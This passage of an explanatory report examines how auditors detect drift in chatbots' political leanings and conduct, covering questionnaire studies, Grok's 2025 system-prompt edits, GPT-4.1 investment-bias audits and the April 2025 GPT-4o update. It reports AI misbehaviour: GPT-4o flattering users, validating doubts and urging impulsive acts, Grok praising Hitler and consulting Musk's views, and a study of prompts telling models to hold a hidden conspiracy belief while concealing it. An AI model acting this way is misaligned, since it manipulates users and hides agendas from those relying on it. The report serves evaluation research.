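GPT-4 agreed with statements as often as GPT-3.5 did, so a general tendency to agree less cannot explain the difference. But GPT-4 chose the "strongly" options less often, which might explain it. If a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one, the average answer counts for 1.31 units for GPT-3.5 and 1.03 for GPT-4. If strong answers are also spread evenly over left-wing and right-wing positions, this alone would bring GPT-4's scores 21% closer to zero, without any answer switching sides. The actual scores were 18% and 22% closer.

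The match may be partly luck. The real test does not weight all statements equally. The percentages in the last two rows also come from 500 runs of each model, apparently including runs where Weber and colleagues told the model to play a political role. Still, milder answers could account for most of the difference. A researcher can check this by rescoring the stored answers with "agree" and "strongly agree" merged. If the shift remains, some answers must have changed between agreement and disagreement.

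Weber and colleagues also compared two different models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using snapshots dated 1 and 14 March 2023, when OpenAI offered both. Someone who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have encountered a real difference, but that difference is not evidence that either model drifted. The comparison of GPT-3.5's June and November versions is closer to the kind of evidence needed to show drift.

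### Whether models have stable political tendencies

Critics doubt that this kind of questionnaire measures anything stable. The Political Compass has no neutral option, and researchers usually require the model to pick an answer without explaining it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites 2024 work by Röttger and colleagues, which found that models' positions change when they can respond freely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites the same work, which describes the results as a "spinning arrow" that moves with the prompt. OpenAI has also criticised the test, saying that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of how people use chatbots.

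Barmettler's own experiment compared two ways of measuring the same models' politics. The first was Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions that candidates for parliament also answer. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of members of parliament. The second was a set of 48 Swiss referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each referendum, the models read a summary from the government's official booklet and had to vote yes or no. Barmettler compared these votes with the parties' official recommendations.

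On Smartvote, the eight models that took both tests mostly agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. The average correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it was −0.77. On the referenda, the correlation was +0.34, and the models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. They agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda.

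Barmettler notes that some of this change comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote. A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict how far left or right it voted, but with only eight models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

Grok voted no in 94% of the referenda and Mistral's model in 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If a new version of ChatGPT began to reject proposed changes as often, its score on a left-right scale would move right if the questionnaire had mostly progressive proposals and left if it had mostly conservative ones.

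The language of the questions also affects some models' answers. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that researchers studying drift typically assume it doesn't. When Barmettler put the referenda to the models in Switzerland's four national languages, Mistral's model gave consistent answers across languages 50% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 98% of the time. Language may therefore be a small problem for recent versions of ChatGPT.

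Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that some tendencies persist through many changes of wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass in 300 prompt configurations, designed so that answering habits unrelated to content, such as preferring a particular option, would cancel out and by themselves produce a score near zero. The larger models still landed mainly in the libertarian-left quadrant. Barmettler cites a comparison by Sakhawat and colleagues in which model identity explained more than 90% of the variance in scores and phrasing less than 2%. In Khetan and Khetan's role-play audit, most models' positions also barely moved as the pressure increased.

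The evidence for a broad lean to the left on questionnaires is therefore good, but claims of drift usually concern much smaller differences. If Political Compass scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across models and wordings together, and phrasing explains 2% of the variance, then the standard deviation due to phrasing is 2 × √0.02, or about 0.3 points. That hardly matters when two companies' models are 4 points apart, but it could matter a lot when two versions of one model differ by 0.3. Using the same wording for both versions removes only the part of the phrasing effect that is the same for both.

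The *Navigating* results also show that a score near the centre in that design can come from a moderate model or from one whose answers have little to do with the statements. If a new version scores closer to zero than the old one, a researcher should check that it still answers consistently when the wording changes.

ChatGPT can have a stable tendency on Smartvote and a different one on referenda, and both can be real, because a value in an audit is a tendency on a defined set of questions. Evidence that ChatGPT has moved on the Political Compass therefore applies to statements like the ones in that test. It does not show how ChatGPT would now vote on a concrete proposal or write about one.

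### Other measurements of ChatGPT and its rivals

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for tracking a model's politics. The researcher specifies each version by its dated identifier, asks the questions in several wordings, and tests the differences between versions statistically. The researcher also compares results from different questionnaires and varies the roles assigned to the model, to see how far the findings depend on the test. Aksoy and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, collecting about 4,000 answers, and found the newer models less left-leaning.

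Testing several wordings is clearly better than testing one, and dated model identifiers prevent a silent switch to a newer version during the test. But neither method can show whether a model has changed its positions or only expresses them more mildly. The result is also not fully independent of the earlier one, because four of the five researchers had worked on the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

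*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026) followed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for 36 weeks. Every week, the researchers asked the same 200 questions on 12 political topics, derived from real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. Weekly measurements are stronger evidence of change than a comparison of two dates, because a single unusual week has less influence and the researchers can see when a shift began.

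The models also hedged more over time, and hedging alone can move an average. Suppose that 20 of a model's 200 answers lean left, 8 lean right and the rest are neutral, for a net lean of 12 to the left. If the model starts hedging on half of the answers on each side, 10 lean left and 4 lean right. The net lean falls to 6, which looks like a move to the right even though no answer has switched sides. Reporting the left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral shares separately would show this.

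Other evidence does not fit a steady move to the right. Barmettler tested for drift over time on Smartvote with 12 pairs, and six moved each way. This rules out only a very consistent trend, since at least 10 of the 12 would have had to move in the same direction to be statistically significant. It is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, because the test drew on models from many companies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to politics in Washington.

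Results from the website Tracking AI, which also uses the Political Compass, suggest the opposite. According to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of the models on both scales, while the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. OpenAI's models may have moved to the right until GPT-5.2 and then back to the left. But Tracking AI and Aksoy and colleagues may have different house effects, which could also explain the disagreement.

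Some newer measures don't use a left-right scale. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give a model matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. The model has to argue for and against both subjects in each pair. A judge then scores sentiment consistency by looking for one-sided rhetoric, such as caveats that appear in only one of the answers. A separate score, for helpfulness consistency, measures how fully the model carried out each request.

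GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for sentiment and 76.3% for helpfulness, an average of 57.2%. A model that favoured the left could get the same sentiment score as one that favoured the right just as much. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5% and Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4%, but the 19-point gap does not show which side Grok 4.3 treats better, or whether it favours the same side in every pair.

The helpfulness score is the average of the judge's separate ratings for each answer, so it does not compare the two sides. A more cautious new version that gave poor answers to both left-wing and right-wing requests would therefore score lower. If ChatGPT's average changed between versions, readers would need the two component scores to tell a change in balance from a change in caution.

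| Source | Versions or period | What it measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March and June 2023 | Answers to opinion polls | Many changes, no direction reported |
| Weber and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both March 2023 | Political Compass | GPT-4 less left-leaning |
| Liu and colleagues | Several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Political Compass, adapted | Rightward, still left of centre |
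| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | Questionnaires in several wordings | Newer models less left-leaning |
| Nogueira and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 36 weeks | Answers about regulation | Slightly rightward, more hedging |
| Tracking AI | GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, among others | Political Compass | GPT-5.6 further left |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, among others | Equal treatment and helpfulness | Not a left-right measure |

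Most of the sources that measured direction found that newer or more advanced models were further right, so ChatGPT's answers to political questions have probably changed somehow. But because the models started on the left, milder or more hedged answers would also shift all of these results to the right. The agreement is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT became less emphatic about left-wing positions than that it adopted more right-wing ones.

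### When the world changes instead

A chatbot's answers can also change because the facts have changed. Suppose an auditor asks in April and October whether the government should raise tariffs, and the government raises them sharply in July. A model that favours moderate tariffs might answer yes in April and no in October, because the same wording now refers to a further increase. This matters for the 200 questions in *Changing Tunes*, since they come from areas where regulation was changing.

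When ChatGPT's answers change because of recent news, whether the change counts as drift depends on how the news reached the model. Retraining on recent articles changes the deployed model, though its political principles may stay the same. If the model found the news through web search, the same model responded to new information, and there was no value drift.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* to separate value drift from prompt effects. They queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" added, which made 12,606 prompts.

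Of the 573 questions, 158 had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. The other 415 had answers that might change with events, such as the controversies a candidate was involved in or the winner of a given state. Cen and colleagues added 32 questions unrelated to the election, on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

Eight of the models had no internet access. The other four could search the web, and three of these were versions of the offline models with a search tool attached. The combination of question and model narrows down the cause of a change:

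| What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only answers about current events, only in models with search | News |
| Answers about the past, in a model without search | The provider changed the system |
| Election answers but not mathematics or medicine, in a model without search | The provider changed how the system handles elections |
| All kinds of answers, in a model without search | A general update |

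Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some of the shifts coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions. To detect them, the researchers represented the meaning of each answer as a list of 384 numbers and measured the distance between answers from different days. This distance measures how much the text changed but not whether it moved left or right.

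Events can also change a model indirectly, because a provider may respond to a debate or a scandal by tightening the rules on what its chatbot can say about a candidate. Cen and colleagues raise this possibility for some of the unexplained shifts. In that case the event would have caused genuine drift, so matching dates would not be enough to show that the news alone caused the shift.

To keep news from affecting the model's answers, an auditor can turn search off, ask about a fixed date, or give the model the same background text in every wave. Barmettler's referendum booklets could serve as that text, because they set out the proposal and the facts as they stood before the vote. A retrained model's training data may still cover what happened afterwards.

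Asking about past events is another safeguard. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by American presidents, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each score, from −5 to +5, rated the action's long-term effect on the country. The most recent action was from January 2026, so one day's news should rarely have changed a score.

Even so, answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than two answers from the same day. The most likely cause is that Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but used the same order for both runs each day. Answers 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers from consecutive days, for every configuration except Mistral's, whose service changed during the month. Shuffling the list therefore had about as much effect as more than three weeks of news and minor updates. An auditor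 can avoid this problem by using the same set of shuffled orders in every wave.

In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5's judgements of all four administrations moved towards zero on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its highest effort setting, the average size of its scores was 1.97 on those days, compared with 2.89 on the other days before 22 September. The scores then returned to their usual level and stayed there. News cannot explain the episode, and Vasilyev found no documented change that would. An auditor who ran one wave that week and another in October would have reported that Claude's judgements, favourable and unfavourable alike, had become much stronger, when they had only returned to normal.

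## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: changes with a known cause

Claude's odd week in September 2026 has no known cause, so nobody can say for certain what Vasilyev's audit detected. But sometimes there is a record of what a provider changed and when, and an auditor can use that change to test the audit itself. If the audit misses a change that certainly happened, a result of no change deserves little trust. A known change shows only that something moved, not where the model truly stands, so it is a more limited check than an election result is for a poll.

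In 2025, xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's instructions, which changed its answers to a set of political questions. The same year, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and the company's own tests did not detect the flattery.

### Changing the instructions on purpose

Researchers can also cause the change themselves. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) gave models a neutral system prompt, then a biased one, and checked whether a statistical test detected the change. The test compares two batches of answers to the same questions. Each answer becomes a list of numbers, as in Cen and colleagues' study, and the test measures how similar the two batches' averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles each question's answers between the batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the difference counts as a change.

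Across seven runs on four models, the test detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged ones. Of the biased prompts, 186 told the model to believe a political conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and the test detected 185 of them.

There is less evidence from a real product. Kröger and Barkett used Grok 4's published system prompt but wrote the biased version themselves, giving it a conservative Christian outlook, so all 37 detections in that run are of a single edit. The test also doesn't show the direction of a change. Levin and colleagues, who devised it, found that even trivial changes, such as typing errors in a system prompt, could trigger it. At a 5% threshold, a weekly check on an unchanged model would also raise two or three false alarms a year.

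### Replaying Grok's old instructions

In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The altered prompt never became public, but later prompts did, and they changed quickly that summer.

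| Date in 2025 | What xAI did |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Used the earliest of the prompts discussed here |
| 6 July | Told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| 8 July | Took Grok offline after it praised Hitler on X, and withdrew the instruction |
| 9 July | Replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 |
| 11 July | Told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media |
| 15 July | Restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

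The *New York Times* used these prompts in an analysis published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions through the API, along with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

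By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted on the data visualisation site FlowingData. On social topics, The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left", not whether its answers had moved.

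One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said the data suggested the left. The new instructions turned a refusal into an opinion, so the size of the measured shift depends on how the refusal is scored.

In system-prompt reconstruction, the auditor pastes an old prompt in front of each question to recreate part of a system that no longer exists. If the model and questions stay the same, the prompt is the only planned difference, and a change larger than chance must come from it. The auditor can also run May's and July's prompts on the same afternoon, which removes the effects of a changed judge and of news between the two dates. An ordinary audit that started in July could not have recovered any of the May system's behavior.

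xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is further evidence that the prompt was the cause.

The number of answers that moved right is weaker evidence of an overall shift to the right than it seems. Suppose 22 of the 41 answers moved right, 14 moved left and 5 did not change. If each of the 36 answers that moved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The pattern by topic is more convincing, because chance alone would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

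heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers swung sharply left just after the Hitler posts, when xAI first changed the instructions, and that the company reversed this shift within days. An auditor whose only July test fell during those days could have reported the opposite of the summer's trend.

### What a replay can miss

Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 two days before the prompt of 11 July, so users received new weights and new instructions almost together. A reconstruction on one model measures only the effect of the instructions on that model. Invented right-leaning shares show the difficulty:

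| | May prompt | July prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 40% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 44% | 47% |

Users in this example went from Grok 3 with the May prompt to Grok 4 with the July prompt, a rise of 7 points. Replaying both prompts on Grok 3 gives a rise of 8 points, and replaying them on Grok 4 gives a rise of 3. Both figures are correct for the prompt's effect on one model, but they differ from the change users saw. Because the prompt's effect depends on the weights, separating the two requires testing both models with both prompts. Nobody can now do this through xAI's API. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists both Grok 3 and the July 2025 version of Grok 4 among the models whose requests now go to Grok 4.3.

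Some behaviour depends on the setting. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the Hitler posts on an outdated instruction that made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X. Survey questions sent through the API contain no hostile thread to mirror, so replaying them with the exact system prompt Grok had at the time could produce calm answers and miss this failure.

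Other behaviour does not come from the wording of the prompt. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question, although its published prompt gave no such instruction, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI said, in a statement quoted on software developer Willison's weblog, that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what the company or Musk had said. To fix this, xAI added a line about "independent analysis" to the prompt. Comparing the published prompts would have revealed the fix but not the searches, and a replay without web search would have revealed neither.

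The API may also add its own text, as Convovo found with Grok in October 2026. If something similar happened in 2025, the model received hidden instructions in addition to the old prompts.

### Opposite movements in one score

The *Times* reported its results by topic, which kept the leftward movement visible. An average over all the questions could have hidden it. In this invented audit of 40 questions, each percentage is the share of right-leaning answers:

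| Topic | Questions | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and the economy | 20 | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| Social issues | 12 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Other | 8 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| All questions | 40 | 46% | 46% | 0 |

The overall score is 46% both times, but the model changed on 32 of the 40 questions. An evaluator with 30 economic questions and 10 social ones would report a move of 2 points to the right, while one with 10 economic and 30 social would report a move of 6 points to the left. Both would be correct about their own questions. A pooling model like Jackman's, which assumes one underlying level and a constant house effect for each evaluator, would have to treat the disagreement as error.

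Reporting each topic separately solves this if the auditor has chosen sensible topics. The auditor can also average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, which gives 6 points in the example. Chance alone makes this average greater than zero, so the auditor needs to repeat the same audit with no known change (a replicate run) to see how large the average normally is.

Anthropic adds an instruction on political even-handedness to Claude's prompt on its website but not in its API. To reconstruct the website's prompt, Phan and colleagues put the public text of the instruction before every API request to Claude Opus 4.7. Sentiment consistency, the score for avoiding one-sided rhetoric, rose from 39.3% to 50.8%. Helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4% because answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful. The average of the two scores barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%,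 so anyone who tracked only the average would have missed both effects.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 with the same users

Movements can also cancel out across users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether chatbots treat people differently according to their politics. A scripted user chats about abortion for seven turns, revealing a view along the way, then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer.

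A judge records whether each of the three replies takes a position or refuses. Presenting both sides without endorsing either counts as a refusal. Replies that take a position get a score from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Whether the model takes a position and which position it takes are therefore separate results for each kind of user.

Timoneda had saved 250 such conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and ran the same script on Grok 4.3 in July. GPT-5.5 judged both sets, so a change of judge cannot explain the differences. Each row covers 150 replies from each release:

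| User's view on abortion | Grok 3 took a position | Grok 3's average stance | Grok 4.3 took a position | Grok 4.3's average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 took a position mostly with liberal users, and mostly after the second push. By then it had done so with 56% of strongly liberal users and 4% of strongly conservative ones. It accommodated both sides, telling strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal and moderately conservative users that the law should restrict it.

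Grok 4.3 answers conservatives more often, and its answers to them still lean conservative, but it gives strong liberals answers near the middle. Timoneda concludes that the newer release is more conservative. That fits the overall pattern, except that Grok 4.3's average answer to moderate conservatives is less restrictive than Grok 3's was, even though it answers more of them. The average answers to strong conservatives can't be compared, because Grok 3 took a position with them only twice.

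If the analyst scores every refusal as 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72 on a ten-point scale. Refusals make up 87% of Grok 3's replies and 80% of Grok 4.3's, so they pull both averages towards the middle. Among replies that took a position, the average falls from about 5.7 to 3.6. Part of that fall comes from a change in which users got an answer. If Grok 4.3 had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been about 4.5. So roughly 1.3 points of the fall come from changes in what Grok told each group, and the other 0.9 from answering more conservatives.

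Most political audits ask questions without describing the user or the user's views, so they could not have detected this change. Timoneda's comparison is limited to one topic and one judge. Its February conversations were not part of the preregistered study and include no users without a stated view. The comparison shows that two releases behave differently, but not why. xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a side effect of other training.

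Timoneda also stresses that the comparison depended on luck and saved files, because Grok 3 can no longer be queried. The name "grok-3" still works, but in July it returned answers from Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off. Someone who sent the script to that name might have wrongly reported that Grok 3 had changed its politics.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

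By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT on 20 April and again on 1 May would have found the same model both times and missed the version in between, which reached a service with 500 million weekly users.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

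Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations on the new version, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave a small share of them the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI launched it based on the users' reactions. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

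The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers. People tend to like flattery, so the test could count the fault as an improvement. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The training had the same weakness because it also relied on users' approval.

Steven Adler, who once led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argues that the company should have had tests for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asks what such tests would have shown.

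### A change that no evaluator measures

Adding more evaluators would not have helped if they had all measured something else. Suppose three evaluators track a chatbot's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), using blank accounts, and an update makes the chatbot agree with whoever is talking to it:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a liberal user | 4.5 | 2 |
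| Answer to a conservative user | 5.5 | 8 |
| Answer to a blank account | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluator A, house effect −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluator B, house effect 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluator C, house effect +2 | 7 | 7 |

A pooling model could estimate all three house effects perfectly and still show no change, because every result it pools is an estimate of the chatbot's answer to a blank account, which has stayed at 5. Reweighting the evaluators or adding a hundred more would narrow the interval around that number but provide no information about how the chatbot treats people who state their views, since none of the evaluators measures that.

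A general detector like the one Kröger and Barkett tested offers some protection against unanticipated problems, because it looks for any change in the answers. But it still depends on the questions asked. Neutral questions about tax policy, for example, give a sycophantic model little to agree with. Unscripted conversation covers a wider range of situations, and OpenAI's testers did sense something that the scores didn't show. After the rollback, the company said it would let such impressions block a launch even when the scores were good.

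Researchers now measure sycophancy directly, but these measurements have the usual problems. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared API results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025, using the same 14 prompts. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, while GPT-5's behaviour completely reversed. GPT-4o's stability makes a general change in the measurement method less likely, but a measurement effect limited to GPT-5 is still possible.

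A long-term trend can be flat even when individual versions vary. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models by release date and found that all of them flattered users, with only a small, statistically insignificant rise in flattery since 2024. An update that lasted less than a week would barely show up in such a plot.

Conversation length also matters. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy, and 94% of the failures that the judges cited came after the first reply, so an audit limited to the first reply would miss most of them.

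*FIGS* also included 110 scenarios in which the user deserved some validation. A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made each of them fail more often in these scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. An evaluator who measured only sycophancy would have recorded an improvement in every model.

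## GPT-4.1 audited twice, a year apart

Auditors rarely have a record of changes like xAI's published prompts. They usually have two sets of answers from different dates, and must decide whether the sets differ more than an unchanged model's answers would. Facchini had this problem with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered in September 2026 under the same dated name as a year earlier.

### The investment test

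Facchini asked the model to act as a venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a start-up and how many euros to put in. Every prompt described the same start-up, which made an AI language-learning tool. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names were three women's and three men's names from each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latin American, Kurdish and Roma. The founder had studied at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 prompts. Facchini sent each one 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

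Because the business is always the same, a gap between the average offers to Harvard and Utah graduates must come from how the model responds to the university. The model's decisions reveal this preference without it stating an opinion, and if the preference is stable, it is a value in the sense used for audits. An investor might have economic reasons to favour an elite degree, so the preference is not necessarily unfair. Like the multiple-choice questionnaires, the test needs no judge.

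The runs took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18 October 2026. Each run used every combination of name and university, which prevents an error that Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in their own audit of hiring decisions, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. When they reworded the instructions for part of their sample, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part happened to be on weaker applications. On identical applications, the rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points. If a second wave had used such a sample, an unchanged model would have appeared to develop a bias.

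### What changed in GPT-4.1

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered graduates of elite universities €16,950 more than other graduates on average. Individual offers had a standard deviation of about €36,000. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, a measure of effect size that doesn't depend on the units:

d = 16,950 / 36,000 = 0.47

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If offers follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.47 means a random offer to an elite graduate is higher than a random offer to a non-elite graduate about 63% of the time. A year later the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37, which corresponds to about 60%.

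Facchini compared nine such effects. The p-values in the table are for the change between the two Septembers.

| Effect on the offer | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p, counting calls | p, counting names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
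| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
| Latin American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

Name effects are relative to White American names, and country effects are relative to American universities. The p-values include the Holm correction for nine comparisons, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. Without a correction, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

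A joint test of whether all nine changes could be zero gave p = 0.005, even when it treated the names as the sample. This is the main evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences changed. A joint test combines several moderate movements, so it can detect a change even when tests of the individual effects do not.

The nine effects are not independent, however. All five name effects fell, and they all use the same six White American names for comparison, so higher offers to those founders could account for much of the pattern. The fall in the elite premium came almost entirely from one pair of universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while the gaps between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin barely changed. Lower offers to Harvard graduates would also reduce the penalties for Chinese and British universities, because Harvard is part of the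 American average. Facchini compared the pairs only as an exploratory check, but the result suggests that "the premium for elite universities fell" is too broad a description.

Other researchers have seen a model change in some ways but not others while its name stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a Claude model's yes-no bias halved while another stayed exactly the same. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary cases it had previously answered. A single overall score might not have shown these changes.

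Facchini's software did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is that the code requested that model.

### Counting calls or counting names

The last two columns of the table differ because the call-level test treats the prompts as fixed, while the name-level test treats the 36 names as a sample. The call-level test therefore shows only whether GPT-4.1's answers to these 216 prompts changed by more than chance, and the name-level test shows whether the change would be expected with other names from the same groups.

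*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, explains the distinction with two possible titles for one study. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Scanning more people on the same six words supports the first title, but supporting the second requires more words. Similarly, more calls about Marie Martin and Pierre Thomas reveal little about how GPT-4.1 treats other French founders.

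Each name received 150 calls per run. If offers to the same name tend to resemble each other, those calls carry less information than 150 independent ones. The design effect measures the loss. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, sets out, it is:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per cluster (in this case, per name) and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Even a small correlation matters when n is large. In 2025 the variance in GPT-4.1's average offer across names was about three times what chance would produce, which implies a ρ of only 0.0135. For comparing groups of names, the 5,400 calls therefore gave about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

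The same reasoning applies to reworded questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses 30 questions in six wordings each and counts the model's 180 answers as 30 independent units.

Clustering by name matters most for the effects of gender and origin, because each name belongs to only one gender and one group. Every name appears with every university, so any general tendency to offer one founder more cancels out when the elite premium is calculated. Facchini calls name-level clustering conservative for the elite premium. But if the claim is about elite universities in general, the universities are also a sample, and the test includes only three pairs.

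The right test depends on the claim. A change in the answers to these exact prompts is enough to show that the served system changed, and the call-level result for French names is strong evidence of such a change. The claim that GPT-4.1 stopped favouring French founders needs the name-level test, where the p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.131 after it.

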